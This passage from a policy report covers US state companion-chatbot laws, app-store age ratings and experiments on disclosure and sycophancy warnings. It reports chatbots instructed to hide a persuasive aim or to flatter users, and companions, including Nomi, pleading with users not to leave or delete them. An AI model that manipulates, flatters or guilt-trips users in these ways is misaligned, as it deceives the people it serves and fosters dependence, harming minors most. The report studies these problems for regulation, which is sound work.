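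The conflict may come from how much other information the children had. A child reading about a made-up game has only a few lines of text and a symbol, so the symbol counts for a lot. In a shop or a playground, the same child knows the series, has seen the trailer and has friends who already own it. These studies also measured how much people *wanted* to watch or play something, not whether they got hold of it. The forbidden-fruit effect is a good reason to test a label on young people before adopting it, but a poor reason to hide the information from parents. Most parents had not seen the effect happen; in Kaiser's survey, 14% said a rating had drawn their child to an unsuitable programme.

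### Whether players understand the loot-box label

Researchers have tested labels for what a game does, such as selling random items, much less than labels for what it shows. Critics objected that the loot-box label, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)", gave buyers too little information, and Garrett and colleagues (2022) found it ineffective in an experiment.

The wording may explain why. A mother could understand every word and still not know that her son would pay before finding out what he had bought, that the item he wanted might turn up once in a hundred tries, or that nothing would stop him from trying again. "Random items" describes the goods, but most critics worry about how the game sells them. Like television's D, the label names the harmless part of what it is meant to warn about.

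A clearer sentence would help only if buyers saw it, and many phone games with loot boxes lacked the label. In the FTC's experiment, parents holding the case often missed a rating printed on the back.

That experiment dates from 2009, Kaiser's definition tests from 1998 and 2001, and the FTC's survey of game ratings from 2006. They covered boxes, broadcast programmes and parents who were usually present at the purchase, so the exact percentages may no longer hold for someone scrolling through an app store. The large differences between labels are more likely to have lasted. Most parents could put film ratings in order and explain an age category such as TV-14, but V was the only television content letter that a majority could define.

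## Laws, app-store rules and ratings that already cover AI companions

State legislatures began regulating AI companions before the industry agreed on a label for them. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, and by September 2026 eleven other states had passed one. A voluntary label would come too late to prevent laws in those states, though it might still influence later ones. App stores and outside reviewers have started rating companions, each by a different standard.

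### Twelve laws and a common notice

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The laws also all require a procedure for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services.

The laws differ more on which chatbots they cover. Seven apply to chatbots that act like people and keep up a relationship over several conversations, while the other five apply to almost any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The table is based on the comparison by Tobey and colleagues. New York's start date comes from Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

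| State | In force | Chatbots covered | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law) | November 5, 2025 | Relationship chatbots | No extra rules for minors |
| California (SB 243) | January 1, 2026 | Relationship chatbots | Injured users can sue |
| Hawaii | By September 2026 | Relationship chatbots | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Most conversational chatbots | Companies must estimate users' ages |
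| Connecticut | 2027 | Most conversational chatbots | No companions for minors if certain harms are foreseeable |
| Georgia | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | Companies must estimate ages where sexual content is a risk |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | 2027 | Most conversational chatbots | Extra rules for minors |
| Oregon | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | Clinical standards for users who stay suicidal |
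| Rhode Island | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | No extra rules for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | Chatbots may not claim to be human to anyone |

Ten of the laws give minors extra protection. Companies must generally take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content and to stop a chatbot from using points or rewards to keep a child talking. They must also prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. Most of these duties apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

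All twelve laws require an identity disclosure, but their common duties do not include a purpose disclosure. Some restrict features that keep children talking, but an adult would learn little about those features from the identity disclosure.

Federal policy helps explain why so many of the laws focus on children. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, notes that a White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. The report counts 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July. This count is higher than twelve probably because it includes states that regulate only chatbots that offer therapy.

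The same report concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments by companies were largely ineffective, and it recommends legislation for chatbots. But it acknowledges that there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. Legislators are therefore relying on individual tragedies, correlations and expert opinion to choose which features to restrict, much as senators did with comics in 1954.

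### California: a warning, then an audit

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A company must disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose this. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours during a long conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

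SB 243 also requires companies to warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This is the closest thing in the law to a rating, but every company has to give the same warning, so it doesn't help parents tell a companion that flirts from one that helps with spelling.

From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often their safety procedures were activated, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The office will publish aggregated data, which may not let parents compare products. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Private lawsuits give companies a reason to comply even if state officials don't enforce the law, but a user first has to discover the violation and show an injury.

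California went much further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The laws signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

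Chatbot developers must now assess the risks to children, show what they did to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). If the company has to hand them over, an auditor could examine the standing instructions and training rewards that users never see. The auditor would then have a large advantage over a game rater, who watches a video supplied by the publisher.

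### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's 2025 law mainly requires notices and a crisis procedure. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bars companies from giving minors a long list of features. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the 2025 law stays in force.

S9051B covers more than products sold as companions. The text of the law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that users talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A general assistant such as ChatGPT fits that definition. The law exempts customer service chatbots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

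The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Some concern dangerous content, such as sexually explicit material or encouragement of suicide, eating disorders or drug abuse. A chatbot also may not encourage a minor to keep their conversations secret or to avoid getting help from adults.

Most of the other rules restrict the chatbot's persona. With a minor, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, even as a fictional character. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, present opinions as its own, make emotional appeals, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". It also may not bring up the user's feelings unprompted. Nomi's plea to the testers who were about to delete the app would break several of these rules if made to a minor.

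New York's rule on fictional characters is unusually strict. Gausen and colleagues allowed role-play that the user has chosen, but New York's law makes no such exception for minors. Read literally, it would stop a character platform from letting a fifteen-year-old talk to Sherlock Holmes, even if every screen carried a notice that Holmes was an AI.

The law's engagement rule prohibits only outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could apparently still train a chatbot on users' heart reactions, as Meta did, if the chatbot stayed within its guardrails and broke none of the law's other rules.

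The law also bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it obtained that information more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Companies may still store the information, but many companions seem to know their users because they use such details.

New York also requires companies to withhold the listed features from every user until they have established that the user is not a minor. They can accept a user's own word only when the user claims to be under 18. They must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that needs no government identification or lets the user remain anonymous to the company. The law resembles the Comics Code, which held every comic to a standard fit for young readers, except that adults can get the unrestricted version of a chatbot by proving their age.

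The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The attorney general can also add to the list any feature that simulates companionship or is deceptive to minors. This power resembles the Comics Code's general clause, except that a state official must exercise it through published regulations.

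### The arguments over New York's law

Common Sense Media, a campaign group that rates AI products and reviews films and games for families, helped write New York's S9051B. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, developed it with the group and Attorney General Letitia James's office, her office announced in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, described significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

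The Business Council of New York State, one of these opponents, objected mainly to the bill's scope. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would cover tutoring tools, language-learning apps, coding assistants and customer service bots, none of which posed the dangers of a companion. The final law partly answers this objection by exempting products such as a customer service bot that can discuss only deliveries, though it probably does not exempt a homework helper that can also chat about football.

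Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also called the law deeply flawed and said companies might have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the group raised free speech concerns about the law's vague language. Google and Meta have a commercial interest in a narrower law, but American courts have struck down several comics and film laws for vagueness, so the objection may matter in court.

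There is a good argument for a broad definition. JCOTS concluded that it makes little sense to regulate products sold as companions separately from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because both use the same kind of model and share many features. If New York's law had covered only products marketed as friends, a company could have avoided it by removing the word "friend" from its advertising, without changing the product.

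The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised more specific problems. In its example, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar containing peanuts the next. The memory rule could stop the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. This is a serious flaw, because the rule applies whatever the purpose and the law has no exception for safety warnings.

The think tank also asked whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or prohibited flattery. A chatbot might say this to a child who had just admitted to being bullied, when a warm reply could help. The law refers to features that produce such outputs "at any point", so a single unexpected sentence might expose a company to a penalty. California's SB 1119 is less strict, since it generally requires reasonable measures and companies can cite an assessment and audit.

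New York's position has also changed quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the 2025 law treated unprompted emotional questions as one of the traits that defined an AI companion. S9051B lists the same behaviour as unsafe for minors. A companion that complies may therefore offer teenagers few relationship features for a label to describe.

### Bills in Congress and a rule in Europe

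Congress had not passed a law on AI companions by December 2026, but senators had proposed several. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the original version would have banned AI companions for minors. The *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*, a bill by Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim, would instead divide chatbots into three tiers.

| Chatbot under the Husted and Kim bill | Notice to minors that it is not human | Reminder to take a break | Other main limits for minors |
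|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | At the start, then every 3 hours | None required | May not claim to be a licensed professional |
| Friend or companion | At the start, then every 60 minutes | Every 90 minutes | No memory of earlier conversations, except to comply with the law |
| Therapeutic support | At the start, then every 60 minutes | Every 60 minutes | Use only under a licensed professional's supervision |

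Companies offering the friend or therapeutic tiers would also have to tell a parent if a minor expressed suicidal thoughts. Companies in all three tiers would have to take reasonable measures against emotional dependency and simulated romance with minors. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

The tiers depend on how a chatbot is "marketed, or reasonably used", so a company would have to take a position on what its product is for. Calling a companion a tutor would not be enough to avoid the stricter rules, because the tutoring tier includes only chatbots that cannot offer companionship. But the bill covers only chatbots that exist mainly for education or to simulate relationships and therapeutic communication. It might not cover a general assistant, even though a survey cited by JCOTS found that 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

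The bill's age rules are also weaker than those in New York's law. Companies would have to ask new users for their age and date of birth, but not check the answers. A thirteen-year-old who entered an earlier birth year would get the adult version. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The rule doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

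The exception could matter a good deal for companions, because a company that advertises an "AI girlfriend" can argue that nobody needs a further notice. That is probably true for most adults, but it means that companies might disclose least about the products people most knowingly use as companions. Article 50 does not require a company to explain what it has trained or instructed the character to do.

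### How Apple's declaration works

App stores have more power over AI companions than any rating body does, because most people get their phone apps from two companies. Apple already required every app to have an age rating, and since November 16, 2026, its age-rating questionnaire has included a question that covers romantic AI companions.

The questionnaire that developers answer in App Store Connect, the site where they manage their apps, has a new declaration called "Dating and Relationships". Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* applies it to features that connect real people for dating, and to a "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Apple's examples include a persistent character or avatar that has romantic exchanges with the user, whether scripted by a person or generated by a model.

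Apple's system then turns the answers into an age rating for each country, as *Set an app age rating* explains. An app with dating or a romantic companion is rated at least 18+. The equivalent rating is 19+ in South Korea and A18 in Brazil. A developer who thinks the Brazilian rating is too high can ask the country's justice ministry for an official one.

Developers have to answer the new question when they submit an update or change their questionnaire, and every app needs an answer by January 12, 2027, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices to developers. 9to5Mac reported that Apple blocked updates from developers who had not answered a previous set of questions by January 31, 2026. A company that never updated its app could have ignored the block, but few companion apps could go long without updates.

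The declaration gives parents a clear warning about age but describes the app poorly. The phrase "Dating and Relationships" covers both apps that introduce adults to strangers and apps in which the user dates a fictional character. A stranger met through the first kind might turn up at the user's house, while the second kind might send messages every night and charge for affection. A parent who sees only the phrase has to find out which kind of app it is.

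A larger gap is that Apple's list has no category for a companion that is not romantic or sexual, and its messaging category covers only communication between users. An app could therefore get a 4+ rating even if its character acts as a devoted best friend, messages the user every evening and pleads with them to stay, as long as its conversations avoid swearing, sex, health advice and the other listed topics. The same behaviour with a minor could be illegal under New York's law.

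Apple's treatment of loot boxes shows how much its age ratings depend on local rules. An app that sells them is rated 9+ in most countries, 16+ in Australia and A18 in Brazil, while South Korea's general list allows them in apps for all ages. Apple has a global rating but raises it where a regulator insists. A future law on friendship companions could therefore change their ratings in one country and leave them at 4+ elsewhere.

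The ratings are also self-declared. Apple can remove an app that misrepresents itself during review or adds undisclosed functions after approval, a rule it restated in autumn 2026. The company says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers in the previous year. But a change to a companion's instructions can make it romantic without adding a new button for a reviewer to find. Apple also removed none of the games that Xiao and Lund had reported for breaking loot-box rules, so parents should not assume that it will check every companion's answer.

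### What Google Play asks for

Google Play's policies on AI content and age-restricted apps have no equivalent of Apple's declaration. Google's *AI-Generated Content* requires chatbot apps to prevent content that the store prohibits, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and to let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. Neither requirement gives parents any information before download.

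A separate policy, which Google announced in October 2025 with a compliance date of January 28, 2026, requires some apps to use Google's tools to block minors. It originally covered gambling, matchmaking and dating. Google's *Preview* (2026) extended it to apps that mainly connect users with random strangers or let them talk anonymously, effective August 26, 2026.

The policy does not mention AI companions. Its dating category could be stretched to include an AI girlfriend, but its examples of random and anonymous chat both concern contact between people. A romantic companion could therefore be an 18+ app on an iPhone but not be among the apps that must block minors on Android, though it would still have an age rating there from the IARC questionnaire.

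Google's rule is stricter than Apple's for the apps it covers. An 18+ rating on an iPhone works mainly through parental controls and age settings, whereas Google expects the developer to block minors. Google already treats the chance of meeting a stranger as a reason to keep children out of an app, but it has not applied that reasoning to a character the developer controls.

### Raters outside the stores

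Common Sense Media tests products and publishes risk ratings, the worst of which is "unacceptable", without needing a company's permission or its answers to a questionnaire. In 2025, it assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with Stanford University's Brainstorm lab. Testers used accounts that presented them as teenagers and recorded how the characters replied. It concluded that companions of this kind were unsafe for anyone under 18. In October 2026, it gave its worst rating to ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI objected.

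This kind of testing can find problems that a questionnaire misses, such as a friendly character that turns manipulative after an hour. It also has the limits that Rauh and colleagues acknowledged in their own walk-throughs. A bad rating shows that the product can behave badly with a determined or vulnerable teenager, but not how often this happens with ordinary users.

Unlike the film and game boards, the group does not depend on rating fees from the companies it judges. But it announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 and a joint California ballot measure with the company in January 2026, so it has had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It still gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, which is some evidence that OpenAI has not captured it.

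Common Sense Media's political work creates the opposite risk. Its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) urged support for S9051B, a bill the group had helped develop. A finding that chatbots endanger teenagers strengthens the case for such laws. David Walsh's campaign group had a similar interest when it found game ratings too lenient. The test results may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to publish full transcripts and let researchers with no stake in the law repeat the tests.

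BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation for American advertisers, is trying to build an accountability scheme with the AI industry. The scheme could get information that Common Sense Media cannot, because members could agree to open their records. It would also depend on companies choosing to join and to stay after an unfavourable decision, which was also a problem for the comics publishers' first association.

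### Meta borrows PG-13

On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that the PG-13 film rating, which parents already knew, would guide Instagram's accounts for teenagers. By default, it said, teenagers would see roughly what they might see in a PG-13 film. Meta also said that its AIs should not give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in such a film.

The Motion Picture Association had not agreed to this and demanded that Meta stop. It called the claim false and misleading, because parents on the film board watch and discuss each film, while Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated systems. The association also feared that parents disappointed with Instagram would come to distrust film ratings. It had already lost control of the X rating in a similar way.

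Meta was right that parents recognise PG-13. Because they know it from film ratings, many would reasonably have assumed some connection with the film board, though Meta had not claimed that the board had rated Instagram. The dispute ended in March 2026, when Meta agreed to limit its references to PG-13. In January, it had already said that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

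PG-13 would have been a poor guide to those characters even with the association's consent. The rating covers swearing, sex, drugs and violence in a finished story. A film in which a lonely woman begs her only friend not to leave could easily be rated PG-13 or even PG. If an AI character says the same words to a thirteen-year-old who is trying to go to bed, the language is just as mild, but the character is begging the child to stay.

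## Experiments on telling users what a chatbot is for

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested whether telling users that a chatbot is an AI changes its influence on them. The state companion laws and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act generally require this disclosure. The experiments also tested whether it helps to tell users what the chatbot is for or how it tends to behave. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

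### A campaign chatbot with its instructions on show

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for two to six turns and then rated the policy again. The chatbot, instructed to hide its aim, argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, using facts and expert opinion. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had proved persuasive before, so that there would be some persuasion for a label to reduce.

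They randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first saw a plain chat window. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card saying that they were talking to an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's methods and instructions added, including the instruction to hide its aim. A highlighted box on the card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and the banner repeated this during the chat.

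Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group with no label, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group that also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The server running the chatbot received no information about a participant's group, so the chatbot could not adjust its arguments to the label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label really did so little. A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, whereas an equivalence test shows whether any effect is small enough to ignore. They had decided in advance to ignore effects of less than 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting views, they estimated that the label's effect was an increase of 0.06 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 1.97 to an increase of 2.08. That whole range is within the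 3.7-point limit, so the label had at most a very small effect.

The most likely reason is that the label told people nothing new. Even in the group with no AI label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one, and 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Only about ten people in that group were mistaken or unsure about this, so the experiment can't show what the label would do for someone who believes that a person is typing.

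The purpose disclosure seems to have worked by making people argue back. In the third group, 15.5% used a phrase such as "not convinced" in the chat, about twice the share in either other group. The third group also rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale than people who saw only the AI label. Only 79.1% later remembered the disclosure, so its effect on those who noticed it was probably larger than the group's average.

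People who saw the campaign's instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them. An AI companion company that voluntarily disclosed as much on its label might meet the same reaction, while a rival that disclosed nothing would avoid it.

### A flattering chatbot with a warning

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life, such as one over excluding somebody, in an eight-turn chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

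One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw the words "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI and warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner added that this behavior had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The table compares each banner with no banner. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

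| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning to it | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that the user was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
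| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The flattery warnings significantly reduced users' trust in the chatbot, how objective they found it, and their desire to use it again. None of the banners significantly changed users' belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. A user could therefore trust the chatbot less and still agree with it that they didn't need to apologize.

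The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided to rule out a benefit only if its plausible range stayed below 0.15. Of the four results for the flattery warnings on belief and amends, only the longest banner's effect on making amends met that test. The warnings might therefore have reduced users' belief that they were right by as much as 0.2. That would still be a small benefit, less than the estimated 0.25 by which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full disclosure reduced persuasion.

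The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that didn't flatter people, and people were asked only after the chat whether they were in the right. It therefore can't show how much the flattery changed their views or how much of that change remained despite the warning. The evidence that flattery has an effect comes from earlier work. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one that didn't flatter them, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

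### Why the results differ

The political card stated a definite purpose, whereas the flattery banner only warned of what the chatbot "may" do. Later experiments count against this difference as the explanation for their different results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots that tried to change their political views. Some first read a general warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side. The warning did not mention the aim of the chatbot they were about to use, yet it reduced attitude change by about 46%, nearly as much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full disclosure did.

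In the second of these experiments, another group also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, not a significant difference. With 1,216 people divided among three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate added benefit from the specific warning. But a general warning can evidently achieve much of the same effect, at least in politics.

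Quoting the chatbot's instructions was probably not essential either, since Orchinik and Rand used a short summary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results can't settle this because the third group got the purpose, methods, quotation and order to conceal all at once. Learning about the concealment may have put people on guard more than the rest did.

A better explanation is the difference between a political opinion and a person's self-image. Someone warned about a campaign chatbot can look for flaws in its argument, but someone trying to resist flattery has to argue against a favorable view of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and their warnings did not change those feelings. A user may also accept that the chatbot flatters people in general and still think it was right in their own case.

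But flattery may be hard to resist on any subject. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots produced in political discussions. If that result holds up, whether the chatbot flatters matters more than whether the conversation is about housing policy or a quarrel with a sister.

The flattery banners may also have been too weak. The political card, which participants had to look at for ten seconds, raised their awareness of being persuaded by about half a standard deviation, while the flattery warnings changed no perception by more than 0.18. Neither experiment tested a flattery warning as blunt as the political card, such as "This chatbot has orders to take your side" with the instructions quoted underneath. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the subject and how much from the stronger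 label.

Telling users a chatbot's purpose can also fail when the chatbot doesn't flatter them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the titles. Without disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% when the researchers warned people in advance and marked the promoted books "Sponsored". The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate reduction.

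Salvi and colleagues found that people were especially likely to choose a promoted book when the chatbot had expressed doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. Buyers can't learn from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the chatbot has undersold the others. The flattering chatbot in the 2025 experiments likewise mentioned the other person in the conflict less often than the unflattering one did. A label could make users suspicious of what either chatbot had written, but it could not give them the information the chatbot had left out.

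A warning may work better if it appears at the moment of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a small experiment with about 150 people, one kind of alert during the conversation made users less likely to go along with a chatbot's manipulative tactics, although they did not report noticing the tactics any more than other users did. The flattery banners, by contrast, changed users' opinions of the chatbot without clearly changing its influence on them. Judging labels only by surveys of whether users noticed or trusted them could therefore lead to rejecting useful labels or approving useless ones.

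### Reminding people who already know

Companion users may need reminding even less than the participants in these experiments, because many deliberately choose an artificial friend. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, cautioned against assuming that mandatory reminders protect these users. They think repeated reminders could worsen the distress of someone who is already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026).

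Other researchers are more hopeful. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) suggests that adding reminders to the chat could help, and reports that some users do not know that chatbots are not real. Each view could be right about different people. A reminder may help a child who believes the chatbot is real but hurt a lonely adult who already knows it is not, so an average across all users could hide both effects.

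Some evidence suggests that a character's own disclaimers make it less appealing. *CompanionSim* (2026), a project on synthetic data about relationships with AI, found that chatbots were rated less likable, less trustworthy and less human when they mentioned being an AI. This is a correlation, and chatbots may be more likely to mention being an AI when a conversation is already going badly. Even if the disclaimers caused the lower ratings, they might not make users less dependent. Participants in the flattery experiment trusted the chatbot less but did not clearly become less open to its influence.

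### Longer use and earlier choices

Neither labelling experiment followed people beyond a single conversation, measured attachment or included minors. Companion use can last much longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 331 were still using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The result is less certain because nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, although the researchers adjusted for this.

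A label on a companion would have to keep working over time, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to their label. The harm may also build up too gradually to see in a single chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that flattering chatbots reduced people's satisfaction with their real social lives over time, but did not test whether a warning would prevent this.

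A longer trial is feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, and measured their loneliness, contact with others and emotional dependence. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, and found no significant effects from either. The same design could be used to randomly assign different labels.

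Such a trial would still not test whether a label affects the decision to start using a companion, which is the decision a label in an app store could influence most directly. In both labelling experiments, the researchers picked the chatbot, and participants saw the label only after agreeing to take part. The closest evidence is that a flattery warning lowered people's stated likelihood of returning, by 0.15 standard deviations with the shorter banner and 0.11 with the longer one. These are small changes in what people said about a chatbot they had just used, but they give some reason to think that a label could affect which companion people choose, even if it does little to protect them once they are talking to it.

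## What an AI companion label would state and how it could be checked

ProMarket proposes a voluntary national rating for AI, led by the industry with federal help. It argues that one national rating could inform consumers without shutting small companies out. A large company can pay lawyers to comply with conflicting state laws, but the average startup has a budget of only $55,000 a month.

### A film-style rating for AI

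Under the proposal, a developer could submit a system to an outside tester and receive a certificate to show consumers. Sample categories include "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" and "financial-advisory". A council of large and small developers, state regulators, consumer advocates, academics and civil society groups would govern the rating body. Members would serve staggered terms so that no group could entrench itself.

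State attorneys general would use existing laws against deceptive business practices to pursue companies that falsified a rating. Texas's attorney general has already settled with Pieces Technology after investigating whether its generative AI tool was as accurate as the company claimed. Attorneys general could also monitor the rating body.

The council would protect against industry capture better than the film system does, because the studios' association helps choose the chair of the film board. It might not remove every advantage large companies have, since film raters with no ties to the industry still gave big studios' films milder ratings than independent films with similar content.

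ProMarket credits the success of film ratings to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations. It leaves out the theatres, which turn children away and prefer to show rated films. The proposal gives app stores no similar role, so an AI companion company that expected a bad rating could choose not to apply for one.

The sample categories also fit companions poorly. None describes a romantic companion for adults, and experts could dispute for years whether an app is "child-safe". An attorney general could much more easily prove that an app sent nine messages a day when its label stated a limit of two.

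### What parents and experts asked for

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked eight American parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology what protections they wanted. Participants read extracts from real conversations between people aged 13 to 21 and characters on Character.AI.

Some participants suggested film-style ratings for characters. One wanted to keep their 16-year-old son away from explicit, violent conversations with Michael Myers, the killer in the *Halloween* films. Others thought a character should inherit its film's rating. That would work for Myers, but participants also noticed that familiar characters could become adult or manipulative in AI form. For example, a chatbot based on a bear from a G-rated film could still beg a child not to log off.

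Participants also wanted to know what the designers had told a character to do and what values it was meant to model. Yu and colleagues propose "AI character cards", similar to nutrition labels, that would list a character's declared age, emotional tone, likely behaviour and limits. For parental controls, participants rejected bare grades such as "Level 1" and wanted five to ten concrete examples of what each level allowed.

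When parents and experts judged the same conversations, parents often called a chat risky because of a single mention of suicide or one flirtatious remark, while experts looked for repetition over time. Raters who gave one overall grade would have to choose between these approaches, but a description of what the companion does would let each reader apply their own.

This was a small study of people who had just read chats the researchers selected, so it cannot show how many parents would use such a card. American parents also said they preferred television's content letters to its age ratings, but could not say what most of the letters meant.

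### A duty of care instead of a label

Some campaigners think voluntary schemes are the wrong approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to test their products for child safety and publish the results.

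The advocacy group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments that hurt their business. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards if only the large companies protect them well. Both points apply to labels, because companies have the least reason to adopt a voluntary label when it would reveal problems with their products.

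In August 2026, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* objected that a duty of care is too vague. People disagree about what counts as harm, so companies would face expensive lawsuits and might protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about mental health or sexuality. This is a real risk for a gay teenager who has nobody else to ask. Published tests would reduce this risk somewhat by giving companies and courts more definite criteria than "harm".

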